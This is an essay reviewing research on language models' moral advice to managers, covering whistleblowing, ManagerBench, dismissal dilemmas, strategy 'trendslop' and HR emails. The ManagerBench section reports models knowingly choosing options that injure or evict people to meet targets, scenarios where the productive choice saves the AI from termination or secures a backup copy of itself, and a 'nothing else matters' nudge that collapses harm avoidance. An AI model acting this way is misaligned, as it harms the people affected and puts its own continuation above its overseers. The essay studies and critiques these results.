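| Is it right to report it? | Above 0.9 |
| Do people report it? | About 0.5 |
| Do you report it? | Above 0.9 |

On all three questions, the models favoured reporting more often when the offence was more serious and less often when the culprit was closer. Closeness affected their predictions about people much more than their other two answers.

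The models gave nearly the same answers to "Is it right?" and "Do you?", so they showed little sign of a value-action gap. Their own decisions did differ from their predictions of what people would do. The researchers call this difference an inconsistency and warn that it could make advice seem detached from how people behave. But a judgement and a prediction can differ without contradiction, since a manager can believe that a clerk ought to report his best friend for fraud and still expect him to keep quiet.

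The match is weak evidence because a model's answer to "Do you report it?" is a hypothetical choice, and so only another statement. An employee who had found a friend's false invoices would want to know whether to report them. *Mind the Gap: LLM Actions vs. Human Social Understanding in Moral Dilemmas* (2025), a conference abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the study, lists the question "Would you advise them to report it?" but gives no separate result for it. The 2026 study does not include the question.

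The models' strong support for reporting offences fits the low loyalty scores that models tend to get on questionnaires and vignettes, but it fits respect for the law equally well, since some of the offences put the victim in hospital. The averages also don't show how the models judged the cases most likely to divide people, such as one in which a sister adds $20 to an expense claim.

It is also unclear whether half of people would report. The models' predictions ranked 80 of the cases much as four annotators did, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, but the annotators judged whether someone *should* report each case, while the models predicted whether people *do*. The researchers acknowledge that they have no data on what people would do in these scenarios. Not all models predict that people will report less often than they should. One of four versions of OLMo, an open model family,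 called reporting right in 58 per cent of cases but predicted it in 75 per cent.

To see which values the models appealed to, the researchers counted words in the models' reasons using a dictionary that assigns each word to a moral foundation. Loyalty words took a larger share as the culprit became closer, especially in the predictions about people. Part of that increase may come from the dictionary. It counts "family" and "kin" as loyalty words, so a model that repeats that the culprit is a family member gets a higher loyalty share. It also counts "company", so a model that argues for reporting fraud because it hurts the company scores for loyalty too. The average reason contained fewer than six dictionary words, so a single word can change the shares considerably. The researchers found similar patterns with a trained classifier, which makes it less likely that the dictionary produced the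 whole effect.

Models can also agree with people about whether a whistleblower acted well but disagree about why she acted, according to *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026). In its case, a physician bills an insurer for services that nobody provided, and a colleague who learns of it either stays silent or reports it to the compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper. Five models, each simulating many different people, rated the colleague's motives on 12 items and moral character on 16 traits. The main claim of a follow-up with the same kind of case is its title, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026). A manager whose employee has gone to the regulator may care more about why he did it than whether he acted well, because the motive affects whether she treats him as conscientious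 or as a troublemaker.

### Targets that hurt people

In most of these cases the model judges or advises from outside, but *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) has it make the decisions. Each of the 2,440 scenarios gives the model a managerial goal, a measure of success and two options. In 1,428 of them, one option achieves the goal but harms people, while the other avoids the harm but performs worse. In a farming example, the more productive option injures some workers. Other harms in the collection include job losses, depression, social isolation and eviction. To make the harmful option tempting, the researchers described the harm as statistically small and hard to trace, added pressure such as the threat of termination, and mentioned that others in the industry already did the same.

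The other 1,012 scenarios form a control set to detect models that look humane only because they avoid any option that causes damage. They have the same structure, but the option that achieves the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. The benefit clearly outweighs the loss, so a sensible manager would accept the damage.

Let H be the percentage of human-harm scenarios in which the model picks the harmless option, and C the percentage of control scenarios in which it achieves the goal. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

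MB-Score = 2 × H × C / (H + C)

The last column below comes from a separate test, in which Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful to humans. On the scale they used, 1 means the goal-achieving option is much more harmful and 4 is neutral. People averaged 2.14 on the human-harm scenarios.

| Model | H | C | MB-Score | Harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 98.3 | 12.8 | 1.07 |
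| Qwen3-32B | 20.5 | 97.4 | 33.9 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 97.3 | 60.7 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 84.6 | 67.4 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 88.7 | 41.5 | 56.6 | 1.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 2.99 |

The MB-Score measures balance, so it can be misleading about how a model treats people. Choosing by coin toss would give 50 on both H and C, and so a score of 50, more than twice Claude Sonnet 4's. Yet a company should prefer a manager that chooses to hurt people in 4 per cent of cases to one that does so half the time. H is the better measure of concern for people, and C shows whether that concern is selective.

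Simhi and colleagues tested eight model configurations. Every model recognised that the productive option was the more harmful one, but several chose it anyway. Configurations that rated the harm as more serious tended to choose that option more often. Qwen3-8B gave the most severe ratings and chose the harmful option in about 93 per cent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest ratings and almost always avoided it. The rank correlation between milder ratings and avoidance, calculated from the configurations' averages, is about 0.55, but it is not significant with so few configurations.

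Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models failed because of "flawed prioritization", not perception. The evidence against a failure of perception is strong, but it is less clear that the models broke a stated value, because nobody asked them how much harm they would accept for a given benefit. As in the second experiment by Huang and colleagues, a model can recognise a value without putting it first. To establish a value-action gap, the researchers could have asked each model beforehand whether a manager may injure 5 per cent of the workers to raise output by half.

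Recognising harm had some influence on each model's choices. All the models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people considered more harmful, and when the harmful option affected 15 per cent of people instead of 5 per cent. Several, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also more willing to cause harm when the benefit was 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The models behaved as if both avoiding harm and reaching the goal mattered, but they gave little weight to avoiding harm.

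Claude Sonnet 4's low C is harder to interpret. Simhi and colleagues call such behaviour overly safe, as if the model sought to protect furniture as well as people. But in the control scenarios, as in the others, the productive option can benefit the AI system itself, for example by saving it from termination or securing a backup copy. A model trained not to act for its own preservation might reject that option whatever it damages. When the researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write some of the scenarios, it refused a small number of requests, all about securing a backup or migrating to another system, which supports this explanation. Because of the cost, they did not test the parts of the scenarios separately, so the results can't distinguish excessive caution from the model's reluctance to serve its own interests.

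Either explanation affects how well these figures apply to people management. A manager who asks a model about overtime does not usually offer it a backup copy of itself. Without that incentive, Claude Sonnet 4 might accept damage to furniture more readily, and other models might more often avoid hurting people. The tests also date from August and September 2025, so the results apply to the models of that time.

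### Dismissing a remorseful employee

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) includes a case that closely resembles the lateness example. Company policy requires the user to dismiss employees after repeated violations, but one employee who meets the criteria has shown genuine remorse and has difficult personal circumstances. The other cases concern a lie to a mother with dementia, a library budget and a hospital's choice between two programmes.

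Each case has nine prompts, three written in the spirit of each of three moral theories: utilitarianism, deontology (which judges actions by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which judges them by the character they express). The facts of the case stay the same, but each prompt adds a different consideration and ends with "Is this morally correct?" Three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each answered all 36 prompts once.

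One virtue-ethics prompt describes leniency towards the employee as mercy, while another describes dismissal as steadfastness and professional integrity. Llama's answers differed in emphasis. Its answer to the mercy prompt was that leniency could be right if the company valued compassion, but that dismissal might be the only right option if the company valued strict adherence to policy. Its answer to the integrity prompt was that dismissal might be justifiable, but that it was crucial to look for alternatives first, such as extra support. Neither answer recommended a decision, and both concluded that it depended on the circumstances and the company's values.

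To detect contradictions, Nokhiz and colleagues had AI agents and human annotators translate the answers into modal logic, a formal language for what is possible, necessary, permitted or obligatory. An obligation to dismiss someone conflicts with an obligation to keep them, since nobody can do both, but a manager may be permitted to do either. Llama's two answers are much closer to permissions than to obligations.

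A manager could follow both answers by offering support for a month and then dismissing the employee if nothing improved. The researchers nevertheless treat the answers as inconsistent, because they read one as permitting a company to uphold its policy without exploring alternatives and the other as requiring it to explore them. But the first answer, about strict companies, did not mention alternatives. The researchers assumed that upholding the policy rules them out.

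Their count of conflicts for the dismissal case is low. Each cell covers three pairs of answers:

| Moral theory behind the prompts | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Utilitarianism | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

That makes four conflicts in 27 pairs. The table also lists no conflicts for Llama under virtue ethics, but the researchers use the pair about mercy and integrity as a worked example of an inconsistency, so the table, the example or both must be wrong.

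Across the whole experiment, Nokhiz and colleagues' tables show 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent. The contradiction rate they stress, up to 78 per cent, comes from the dementia case under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Even some of the 19 conflicts are doubtful. In the example they give for the dementia case, one of Llama's answers makes the rightness of the lie depend on motives and consequences, and the other makes it depend on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm, but a thoughtful person could hold both views.

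The study therefore shows only that the virtue named in a prompt can change which considerations the answer stresses. It doesn't show that these models would keep an employee when the manager mentions mercy and dismiss her when the manager mentions integrity. Still, a manager who wants support for a decision will probably name the virtue that favours it. As for stated values, Llama endorsed compassion, consistency and the company's right to set its own standards without ranking them, so its answers would fit almost any set of questionnaire scores.

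### Strategic advice

Questions of strategy usually involve less obvious moral conflict than questions about people. If models give uniform advice on both, their uniform advice about people may not come from a moral value. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked models to take sides in seven tensions that companies face. Across different company contexts and prompt styles, the models predominantly favoured differentiation (making a product distinctive) over commoditisation (competing with a standard one), long-term over short-term strategy, and using technology to augment workers' jobs over automating them.

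Romasanta and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The researchers expected advice based on the details of each case to vary, but the models clustered around the same answers. They often still did so when the researchers reworded the prompts or asked for pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies instead of choosing one.

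Romasanta and colleagues call the result "trendslop" and attribute it to the training text, in which words such as "augmentation" sound progressive and "commoditisation" sounds dated. If so, a model's advice to augment workers' jobs may not reflect compassion, even though it seems caring and fits the model's stated values. The same models also preferred differentiation to commoditisation, which has no obvious connection with kindness, and a general preference for whatever management writing praises would explain both choices.

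Uniform advice can be good advice. If most companies would do better with a long-term strategy, a model that usually recommends one will usually be right. Showing that a model ignores context requires cases where the details clearly favour the unfashionable option, such as a firm that will run out of cash in six weeks. Recommending a five-year investment programme to that firm would be poor advice, however good the general principle. Similarly, someone who suspects that a model recommends leniency only because it sounds enlightened could test it with the case of an employee whose repeated lapses put patients at risk.

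The strategy study seems to conflict with the INSEAD experiment, where the models disagreed widely and changed their advice as the risk grew. This is probably partly because the two studies varied different details. Physical danger is an obvious reason to escalate, while a company's size or industry affects strategy less obviously. The studies also used different models and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

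### Models, settings and wordings

Two managers with the same facts can get different advice because they use different models, run the same model in different settings, or word the request differently. ManagerBench measured the effect of all three by the percentage of cases in which the model avoided harming people. To test wording, Simhi and colleagues added a nudge along the lines of "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters".

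| What differs | Comparison | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 and 95.9 |
| Setting | GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort | 88.7 and 87.5 |
| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro with limited and unlimited reasoning | 34.3 and 56.0 |
| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro without and with the nudge | 56.0 and 0.7 |
| Instruction | GPT-4o without and with the nudge | 44.1 and 9.5 |
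| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 without and with the nudge | 95.9 and 89.6 |

The choice of model makes the largest difference in the table, at 89 points. The INSEAD experiment also found large differences between models, although its brand names only roughly indicate how a model behaves. The model labelled "Mistral" never escalated in one mode and escalated immediately in another, so some of the apparent difference between companies may come from different default settings.

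Much of Gemini's improvement on ManagerBench with more reasoning may have come from giving its answers in the required form more often, though Simhi and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning can help models with such dilemmas. With limited reasoning, Gemini often failed to use that form, and the researchers counted a missing choice as wrong in both sets of scenarios. Compared with unlimited reasoning, its score for avoiding human harm was about 61 per cent as high, and its score on the control set about 57 per cent as high. Both scores would fall to about 60 per cent of their unlimited-reasoning levels if four in ten answers were unusable and the model's choices had not changed. GPT-5, which had no such problem, hardly changed with more reasoning.

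The nudge tells the model to disregard everything except the goal, so it changes more than the wording. A model that then ignores the workers is following its instructions, which developers also want, though this might be a different value from care. Simhi and colleagues also tried ordinary paraphrases and got consistent results, but as with questionnaire averages, consistent overall results can hide changes in individual answers. The prompts about mercy and integrity fall between the nudge and a paraphrase, since they keep the facts the same but add an argument for one side.

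Answers that change because the facts have changed should be counted separately. A model that escalates because the colleague flies passenger jets, or spares the workers because more of them would suffer, is responding to a fact that should matter. A study that counts every change of answer as instability would penalise good judgement as well as carelessness.

The effects also combine, so a ranking of models may hold only for one set of instructions. Without the nudge, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided hurting people in 56 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 44 per cent. With the nudge, GPT-4o still avoided it in more than 9 per cent of cases, but Gemini in fewer than 1 per cent. A company that chose Gemini for being more considerate, then told it to put targets above everything else, would have picked the wrong model. To find out how a model will treat its staff, the company has to test it with the system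 prompt and reasoning mode it intends to use.

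## Comparisons with human managers

Managers who don't use a model also disagree with one another and apply rules unevenly. They may not act on their stated values either, since Huang and colleagues found that people's choices matched their stated values only modestly. A company deciding whether to use a model therefore needs to compare its advice with what managers would do without it. Few studies allow that comparison, because most participants are not managers.

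### Who the humans are

Only two studies report answers from professional managers. *Presenteeism in the Age of AI* (Dias, 2025), a master's thesis from Lisbon, compared 119 human resources managers with five AI tools. *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026) reports on 300 organisational leaders but has serious defects.

In a third study, *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) had a model imitate chief executives, none of whom took part. They compared the imitations with 307 people whom Crone and Laham had tested in 2015. They describe those people only as a general-population sample and don't say what jobs they had or how Crone and Laham recruited them.

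The remaining studies use other groups. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) tested 276 applicants for pilot training, aged 18 to 29. *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* (Geleilate and Humberd, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) describes giving a management case to MBA students. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used a single newspaper columnist as the human adviser. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) used 22 members of the public in its first experiment and added professional philosophers in its second.

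The right baseline depends on the question. Practising managers are the right comparison for testing whether employees would fare differently if their managers followed a model's advice. Experts are a better comparison for judging whether that advice is good, at least where they agree. To find out whether models have a larger value-action gap than managers, researchers would have to give both groups the same values questionnaire and the same cases, with the models answering as themselves. None of these studies does that, so a model could outperform everyone in them and still contradict its stated values.

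### Employees who come to work ill

Dias's cases are about presenteeism, or going to work despite being ill. Research that Dias reviews found that people often do this because they fear losing their jobs or damaging their careers. Ordering such an employee to go home may protect her health but also confirm her fear. A compassionate manager could therefore either send her home or let her stay and do lighter work.

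Each manager and each AI tool judged eight scenarios. The tools varied less among themselves than the managers did and tended towards analytical reasoning, though they differed in leadership style. The managers combined analysis with intuition from experience. Dias concludes that AI tools may be consistent and fast but may lack the nuanced ethical reasoning these cases require.

The smaller variation doesn't support the claim about ethical reasoning, because five tools would agree whether they all gave wise advice or all made the same mistake. The managers' disagreement may come from nuance, but it could also come from different company rules or carelessness.

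Five tools are also too few to measure variation well. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. I would treat this master's thesis as a first indication that AI tools agree with one another more than managers do.

*The Context Sensitivity Paradox* is too unreliable to settle the matter, even though its 240 workplace scenarios make it look like a much larger test. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its models date from 2024. It labels its version of GPT-4 a "January 2025 snapshot", although the researchers say they used it in September 2024. Participants supposedly saw only one variant of each of 15 basic cases, yet each answered 20 scenarios.

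The researchers divide each person's variation into three parts that must add up to 1, but the averages they report imply parts of 0.155, 0.274 and 0.329, which add up to 0.758. They also acknowledge that they chose the models' main temperature setting after seeing that it gave about as much variation as the leaders showed, so the similarity is a result of that choice.

### Simulated chief executives

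Researchers seldom get chief executives to fill in questionnaires, so Garzon-Vico and colleagues at University College Dublin tried to simulate the executives. They first collected video interviews, news articles and statements from annual reports for each of 25 leaders of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. They then used software to score the moral language in these texts from 0 to 10 on each of the five foundations.

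They then used an OpenAI model to create four personas of each executive. The first had only demographic information, such as age, education and career. The second had only the texts, the third had the foundation scores with demographic information, and the fourth had both the scores and the texts. All the personas took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. These are the correlations between their questionnaire results and the software's scores:

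| Foundation | Demographics | Texts | Scores | Scores and texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | −0.31 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| Purity | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The personas in the "Scores" column came closest on every foundation. Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that scores grounded in theory make personas more faithful than the executives' own words do, and suggest that the texts add noise. But the researchers checked each of these personas' results against the same scores they had put in its prompt. They had also told it to leave out its own opinions and base its responses "strictly on the provided data". If one persona receives a care score of 8 and another receives 5, the first only has to agree more strongly with the care items than the second does.

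Correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 therefore show that the model can often tell which foundation an item is about and adjust its rating to fit. They are not evidence of the model's own values, because the same model produced all 25 profiles and would presumably have produced different profiles if the researchers had given it different scores.

The correlations are not evidence of the executives' values either, since no executive took the questionnaire. The scores come from public language, some of which journalists or press officers may have written. Drug company leaders also have commercial reasons to talk about suffering patients, regardless of how they would handle redundancies. The personas that had only the texts add to this doubt because their care results were not positively related to the software's care scores, so the model and the software apparently interpreted the same words differently.

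Authority is the exception among the personas with scores, and the researchers do not explain why. Limited variation does not fully explain it, because the executives' median scores span about 0.8 of a point for authority and only 0.7 for loyalty, yet loyalty still correlated at 0.63 with the questionnaire. Chance could account for much of the difference between the two correlations, since with 25 executives their 95 per cent intervals overlap (about −0.23 to 0.54 for authority and 0.31 to 0.82 for loyalty).

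The model's usual answers may still have influenced the results. When personas that had been given scores took the questionnaire, their results differed from those scores by an average of 2.0 points out of 10 on care and 1.9 on fairness, but only 0.8 on purity. The questionnaire results were probably the higher ones, which would mean that the personas exaggerated care and fairness most. That would resemble how most models answer without a persona. However, the software and the questionnaire may use their 0-to-10 scales differently, so this is only suggestive.

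### Killing one person to save several

Garzon-Vico and colleagues then used the version with scores to create personas of 181 executives and gave the personas six sacrificial dilemmas. In one, pushing a very large person off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. The personas rated such actions from 1 (absolutely unacceptable) to 6 (absolutely acceptable). The researchers told the personas to rely on one foundation score at a time in one condition and on all five in the other, and ran each condition five times.

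The personas also took the questionnaire again. Garzon-Vico and colleagues correlated each foundation with the average rating for sacrifice and compared the results with those of Crone and Laham's 307 participants:

| Foundation | People | Personas using one score | Personas using all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fairness | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Loyalty | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
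| Authority | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Purity | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.01 |

People who scored higher on care or purity found sacrifice somewhat less acceptable. These relationships were almost absent among the personas. The difference between people and personas on care was statistically significant in both conditions, but Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that the personas reproduce the structure of human moral reasoning with less intensity. They base this partly on finding no significant difference in most of the other correlations. But people's correlations for fairness, loyalty and authority were close to zero, so the personas could match them without having any moral structure.

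The regressions show the same problem. In a regression on standardised scores, R² (the share of variation that the predictors account for) equals the sum of each coefficient multiplied by the matching correlation. Crone and Laham's participants had coefficients of −0.25 for care, 0.06 for fairness, 0.21 for loyalty, 0.07 for authority and −0.25 for purity, so

R² = (−0.25 × −0.21) + (0.06 × −0.09) + (0.21 × 0.04) + (0.07 × −0.04) + (−0.25 × −0.16) ≈ 0.09

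For the personas that used all their scores, R² ranged from 0.003 to 0.015. In a sample of 181, five sets of random numbers would give an average R² of 5/180, or about 0.028. The personas' moral profiles therefore predicted their judgements no better than random numbers would. In the other condition R² averaged 0.036, which is hardly better. Garzon-Vico and colleagues regard this second condition as more stable, but its results were mostly consistent in showing no relationship between profiles and judgements.

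The researchers suggest that the weak aversion to harm is realistic because executives reason in a detached, calculating way, and they call it a distinct "CEO flavor". They have no answers from executives to support this. A simpler explanation is that the model copied the example in the published instructions for the dilemmas, which contains six sample ratings averaging 3.17. The personas' ratings averaged 2.99, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3.

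Those instructions also refer to demographic information and a file search, but not to foundation scores. If the researchers used them as printed, the scores may have had little chance to influence the answers. Even a close match with people's answers would have been little evidence about management decisions, because managers rarely have to choose between one death and five.

### Outperforming people on prepared cases

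Mittelstädt and colleagues used questions closer to working life, from a situational judgement test that describes 12 awkward situations in teamwork. For each situation, respondents choose the best and worst of four possible responses. In one, two team members argue heatedly about how to do a shared task, and the options include asking an uninvolved colleague to mediate and asking to postpone the discussion.

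Each correct choice earns a point, and mistaking the best response for the worst, or the reverse, loses one. Scores therefore range from −24 to 24. The answer key comes from the ratings of 109 team-development consultants and is not public, so the chatbots could not look it up. The researchers gave each chatbot the test ten times:

| Respondent | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
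| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | 0.66 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 | 1.36 |
| You.com | 16.8 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 | 1.14 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 | 3.27 |

The first three chatbots scored significantly higher than the applicants, while the other two scored about the same. These models are old, so the result mainly shows that chatbots could already do this in 2024. People trying to get a job tend to do well on these tests, which made the applicants a hard group to outscore. But their average age was 21.5, so most can't have had much experience managing people.

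The test also rewards agreement with consultants. A model trained on a great deal of management advice may give the answers consultants recommend without being a good colleague. Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that their results do not show that models would behave in a socially competent way. They also note that the answer key reflects Western judgements.

Meincke and colleagues used an even more demanding baseline, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, they had GPT-4 answer 20 published questions, with one of Appiah's answers as a guide to style. The 187 raters (18 clergy and academics, 69 MBA students and 100 online participants) did not know who had written which answer.

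They rated the two sources about equally useful, and 57 per cent preferred GPT-4's advice when they had to choose. (Knowledge at Wharton gives 59.6 per cent for "random participants", which may mean only the online group.) The result is impressive, but readers can find advice useful even when it is wrong. Appiah attributed the result partly to the model's persuasiveness. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of his published answers.

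Meincke and colleagues looked at trust in a second experiment with 642 people. Before seeing any advice, 72 per cent did not prefer an AI response. The figure was 53 per cent among those who saw both answers with their sources, and 46 per cent among those who did not know the sources. People's first reaction to the idea of AI advice is therefore a poor guide to how they will rate the advice itself.

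In all these cases, somebody had already turned a situation into a short, clear question. Kilov and colleagues tested whether this makes the models look better than they are. Their first experiment used 12 vignettes from published collections. Such vignettes tend to highlight the morally relevant facts. Six models and 22 people named those facts, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgement and listed any further information they would need. The researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of the four to six human answers to each vignette, which favoured the humans.

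A further 590 members of the public compared the answers in pairs. The researchers analysed their choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how strong each competitor is from who beats whom. If a language model has an advantage of β over the human answers, the probability that an assessor prefers its answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o's β for identifying the relevant facts was 0.33, which gives a probability of 58 per cent. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and every model did significantly better on at least one.

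For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios in which the relevant facts sit among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than humans at identifying what mattered morally. The researchers infer that ordinary vignettes may make models look much better than they are, because the irrelevant details have already been left out. That is probably right, but the models may also have seen the old vignettes in training, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, and they could not have seen the new ones. This difference may explain part of the reversal.

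The lateness case has the same weakness as an ordinary vignette, because it puts the sick father and the three warnings side by side. A real manager's message might mention the father only while explaining why the employee could not attend a training day. A model that gives considerate advice on the short version might overlook him in the longer message. Failing to notice what matters is different from caring too little about it, but the employee could lose her job either way.

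### What people do with the advice

A model's advice can also differ from what the manager does after reading it. In the MIT Sloan Management Review experiment, MBA students played managers in Amazon's delivery division whose drivers had been switching off an app that tracks speeding, hard braking and phone use. The drivers found the app invasive and sometimes unfair, and said it added to their stress. One group of students consulted ChatGPT before proposing three solutions in their own words, and the other relied on their own reflection and experience.

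The students who consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose solutions based on control, such as punishing drivers, installing more cameras or encouraging drivers to report one another. The others were more likely to suggest listening to the drivers, negotiating better conditions or reviewing workloads. The difference held even when ChatGPT had suggested more humane measures, so Geleilate and Humberd think that using the technology may itself make people think in a more detached and analytical way.

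Another possible explanation is that the instruction to rely on one's own experience led the second group to remember what it feels like to be watched at work. If so, the instruction made that group more humane, and ChatGPT did not make the other group less humane. A third group that consulted a colleague or a management handbook would help separate the two explanations.

Whatever the cause, the students' proposals did not simply follow ChatGPT's suggestions. Researchers who scored only the model's text would have counted its humane suggestions as compassionate, even if the drivers ended up with more cameras. A model's compassionate answers to case studies are therefore not enough to predict how employees will fare.

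### One model and many managers

The standard deviations in the teamwork test, 0.66 to 1.40 for the chatbots and 3.27 for the applicants, measure different things. Each chatbot's figure comes from one chatbot taking the test ten times, while the applicants' figure comes from 276 people taking it once each. The applicants' figure therefore includes real differences between people as well as chance variation in a single attempt, so the gap does not by itself show that chatbots are steadier than people.

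A rough calculation can separate the two. In earlier human samples the test's internal consistency, α, ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. The usual formulas give

spread between people = 3.27 × √α, or about 2.2 to 2.7

spread from measurement error = 3.27 × √(1 − α), or about 1.9 to 2.4

The chatbots' repeated runs are more comparable to the second figure, so the chatbots are still steadier than a person, but by less than the table suggests. Differences between people should be compared with differences between chatbots, whose five averages have a standard deviation of 2.2. On this test, the choice of chatbot mattered about as much as the choice of applicant. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five chatbots, but it is a reason for caution about Dias's finding that AI tools vary less than managers.

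Asking one model a hundred times gives a precise estimate of how that model tends to answer, but doesn't show how another model or a manager would answer. Raising the temperature makes its answers vary more, but that variation doesn't reflect different experiences, such as working in different companies or having to dismiss a friend. Persona prompts don't solve the problem either, since the 181 simulated executives all came from one model and are therefore no more independent than the repeated runs that Nunes and colleagues used.

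An average can also hide errors that a whole group of models shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a much higher average than the applicants. But in one of the 12 teamwork situations, 59 per cent of the applicants chose the response that the consultants considered best, and none of the five chatbots chose it in any of their ten runs. If 40 managers all followed one of these chatbots in that situation, none would choose the best response, compared with about 24 if they judged it as the applicants did.

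Two employees with the same record may be treated differently because they have different managers, and a company could reasonably want a model to reduce that variation. But an employee who thinks her manager has treated her unfairly can usually ask someone else to review the case. If the manager and the reviewer consult the same model, the second opinion may repeat the first.

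## How models express empathy, and what it shows

A manager who has already decided to dismiss an employee may ask a language model only to write the letter. Models do this well, and their messages are usually warm. This warmth does not establish that a model has the compassion it claims to have, because a kindly worded letter can still have harsh content.

### Difficult emails

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and models write such messages. In its game, HR Simulator, the player is an HR officer who has to deal with five awkward situations by email. In one, a new engineer has asked for a private office, which the company reserves for more senior staff, and the player has to turn him down without dampening his enthusiasm. In another, the player has to persuade Dave, a remote hire with a newborn son, to come into the office at least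 three days a week. GPT-4o plays the recipient, replies in character, and then judges whether the email achieved its goal.

The researchers analysed more than 600 emails:

| Writer | Emails that passed |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54% |
| Qwen 3 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% |
| People | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% |

The two best models passed about twice as often as people, while the other three did about as well as people. A professional could probably do better than the human players did, because some of them didn't take the task seriously or lost patience with it. One told the engineer that his wish for an office was "a you problem", and another threatened to kill an employee. Nguyen and colleagues think some of the curt emails express annoyance after repeated failures.

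GPT-4o may also favour the way models write. Only 22 per cent of its own emails passed, so it didn't obviously favour those, but models write longer emails than people do, and a model judge may rate longer emails more highly. When the researchers held the models to human lengths, Kimi K2's pass rate fell to 30 per cent and Qwen 3's to 14 per cent. They compare these rates with a human rate of 6 per cent and conclude that length explains only part of the models' advantage. But the human emails should not have changed, and the researchers don't explain why the human rate fell from 23.5 per cent. Against that original rate, Kimi K2 would still be ahead, but Qwen 3 would be behind.

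The strongest models also beat people when GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4 Fast judged the emails, which makes a quirk of GPT-4o a less likely explanation. But all four judges are language models and no human recipient read the emails, so the results show which emails work on models. Nguyen and colleagues chose this set-up partly because they expect models to read some office email in future.

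Having a model rewrite a person's draft often worked better than having either write alone. On the request for a private office, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each passed 40 per cent of the time when they wrote the email themselves and nearly 100 per cent of the time when they rewrote a person's. Nguyen and colleagues think many of the human drafts said the right thing but in the wrong tone. The advantage over a model writing alone was less consistent with the other judges, and smaller for the models that wrote best on their own, which had less room to improve.

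### Tone and decision

The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rate each paragraph of the emails from 1 to 7 for empathy and for formality, then averaged the ratings. Almost all the models' emails were both formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. The researchers compared these ratings with those of two human annotators on only four emails, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but the difference in style is large.

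An email can be rated more empathetic without giving its reader more help or information, as Dave's case shows. One player told him that the company was very rigid and made no allowance for special circumstances such as his childcare. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewrite congratulated him on the birth of his son and acknowledged how hard it can be to balance work and family. The empathy rating rose by 5 points on a scale that spans only 6. But under the task's rules, neither writer could let Dave keep working from home or mention the company's poor results, which were part of the reason for the new policy. A warm email could therefore leave him knowing less about the decision than a blunt one.

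The judge's instructions in this scenario make the same separation. Dave has to agree in writing to come back, and "What he actually thinks does not matter." An email can therefore pass by getting an employee to accept something bad for him.

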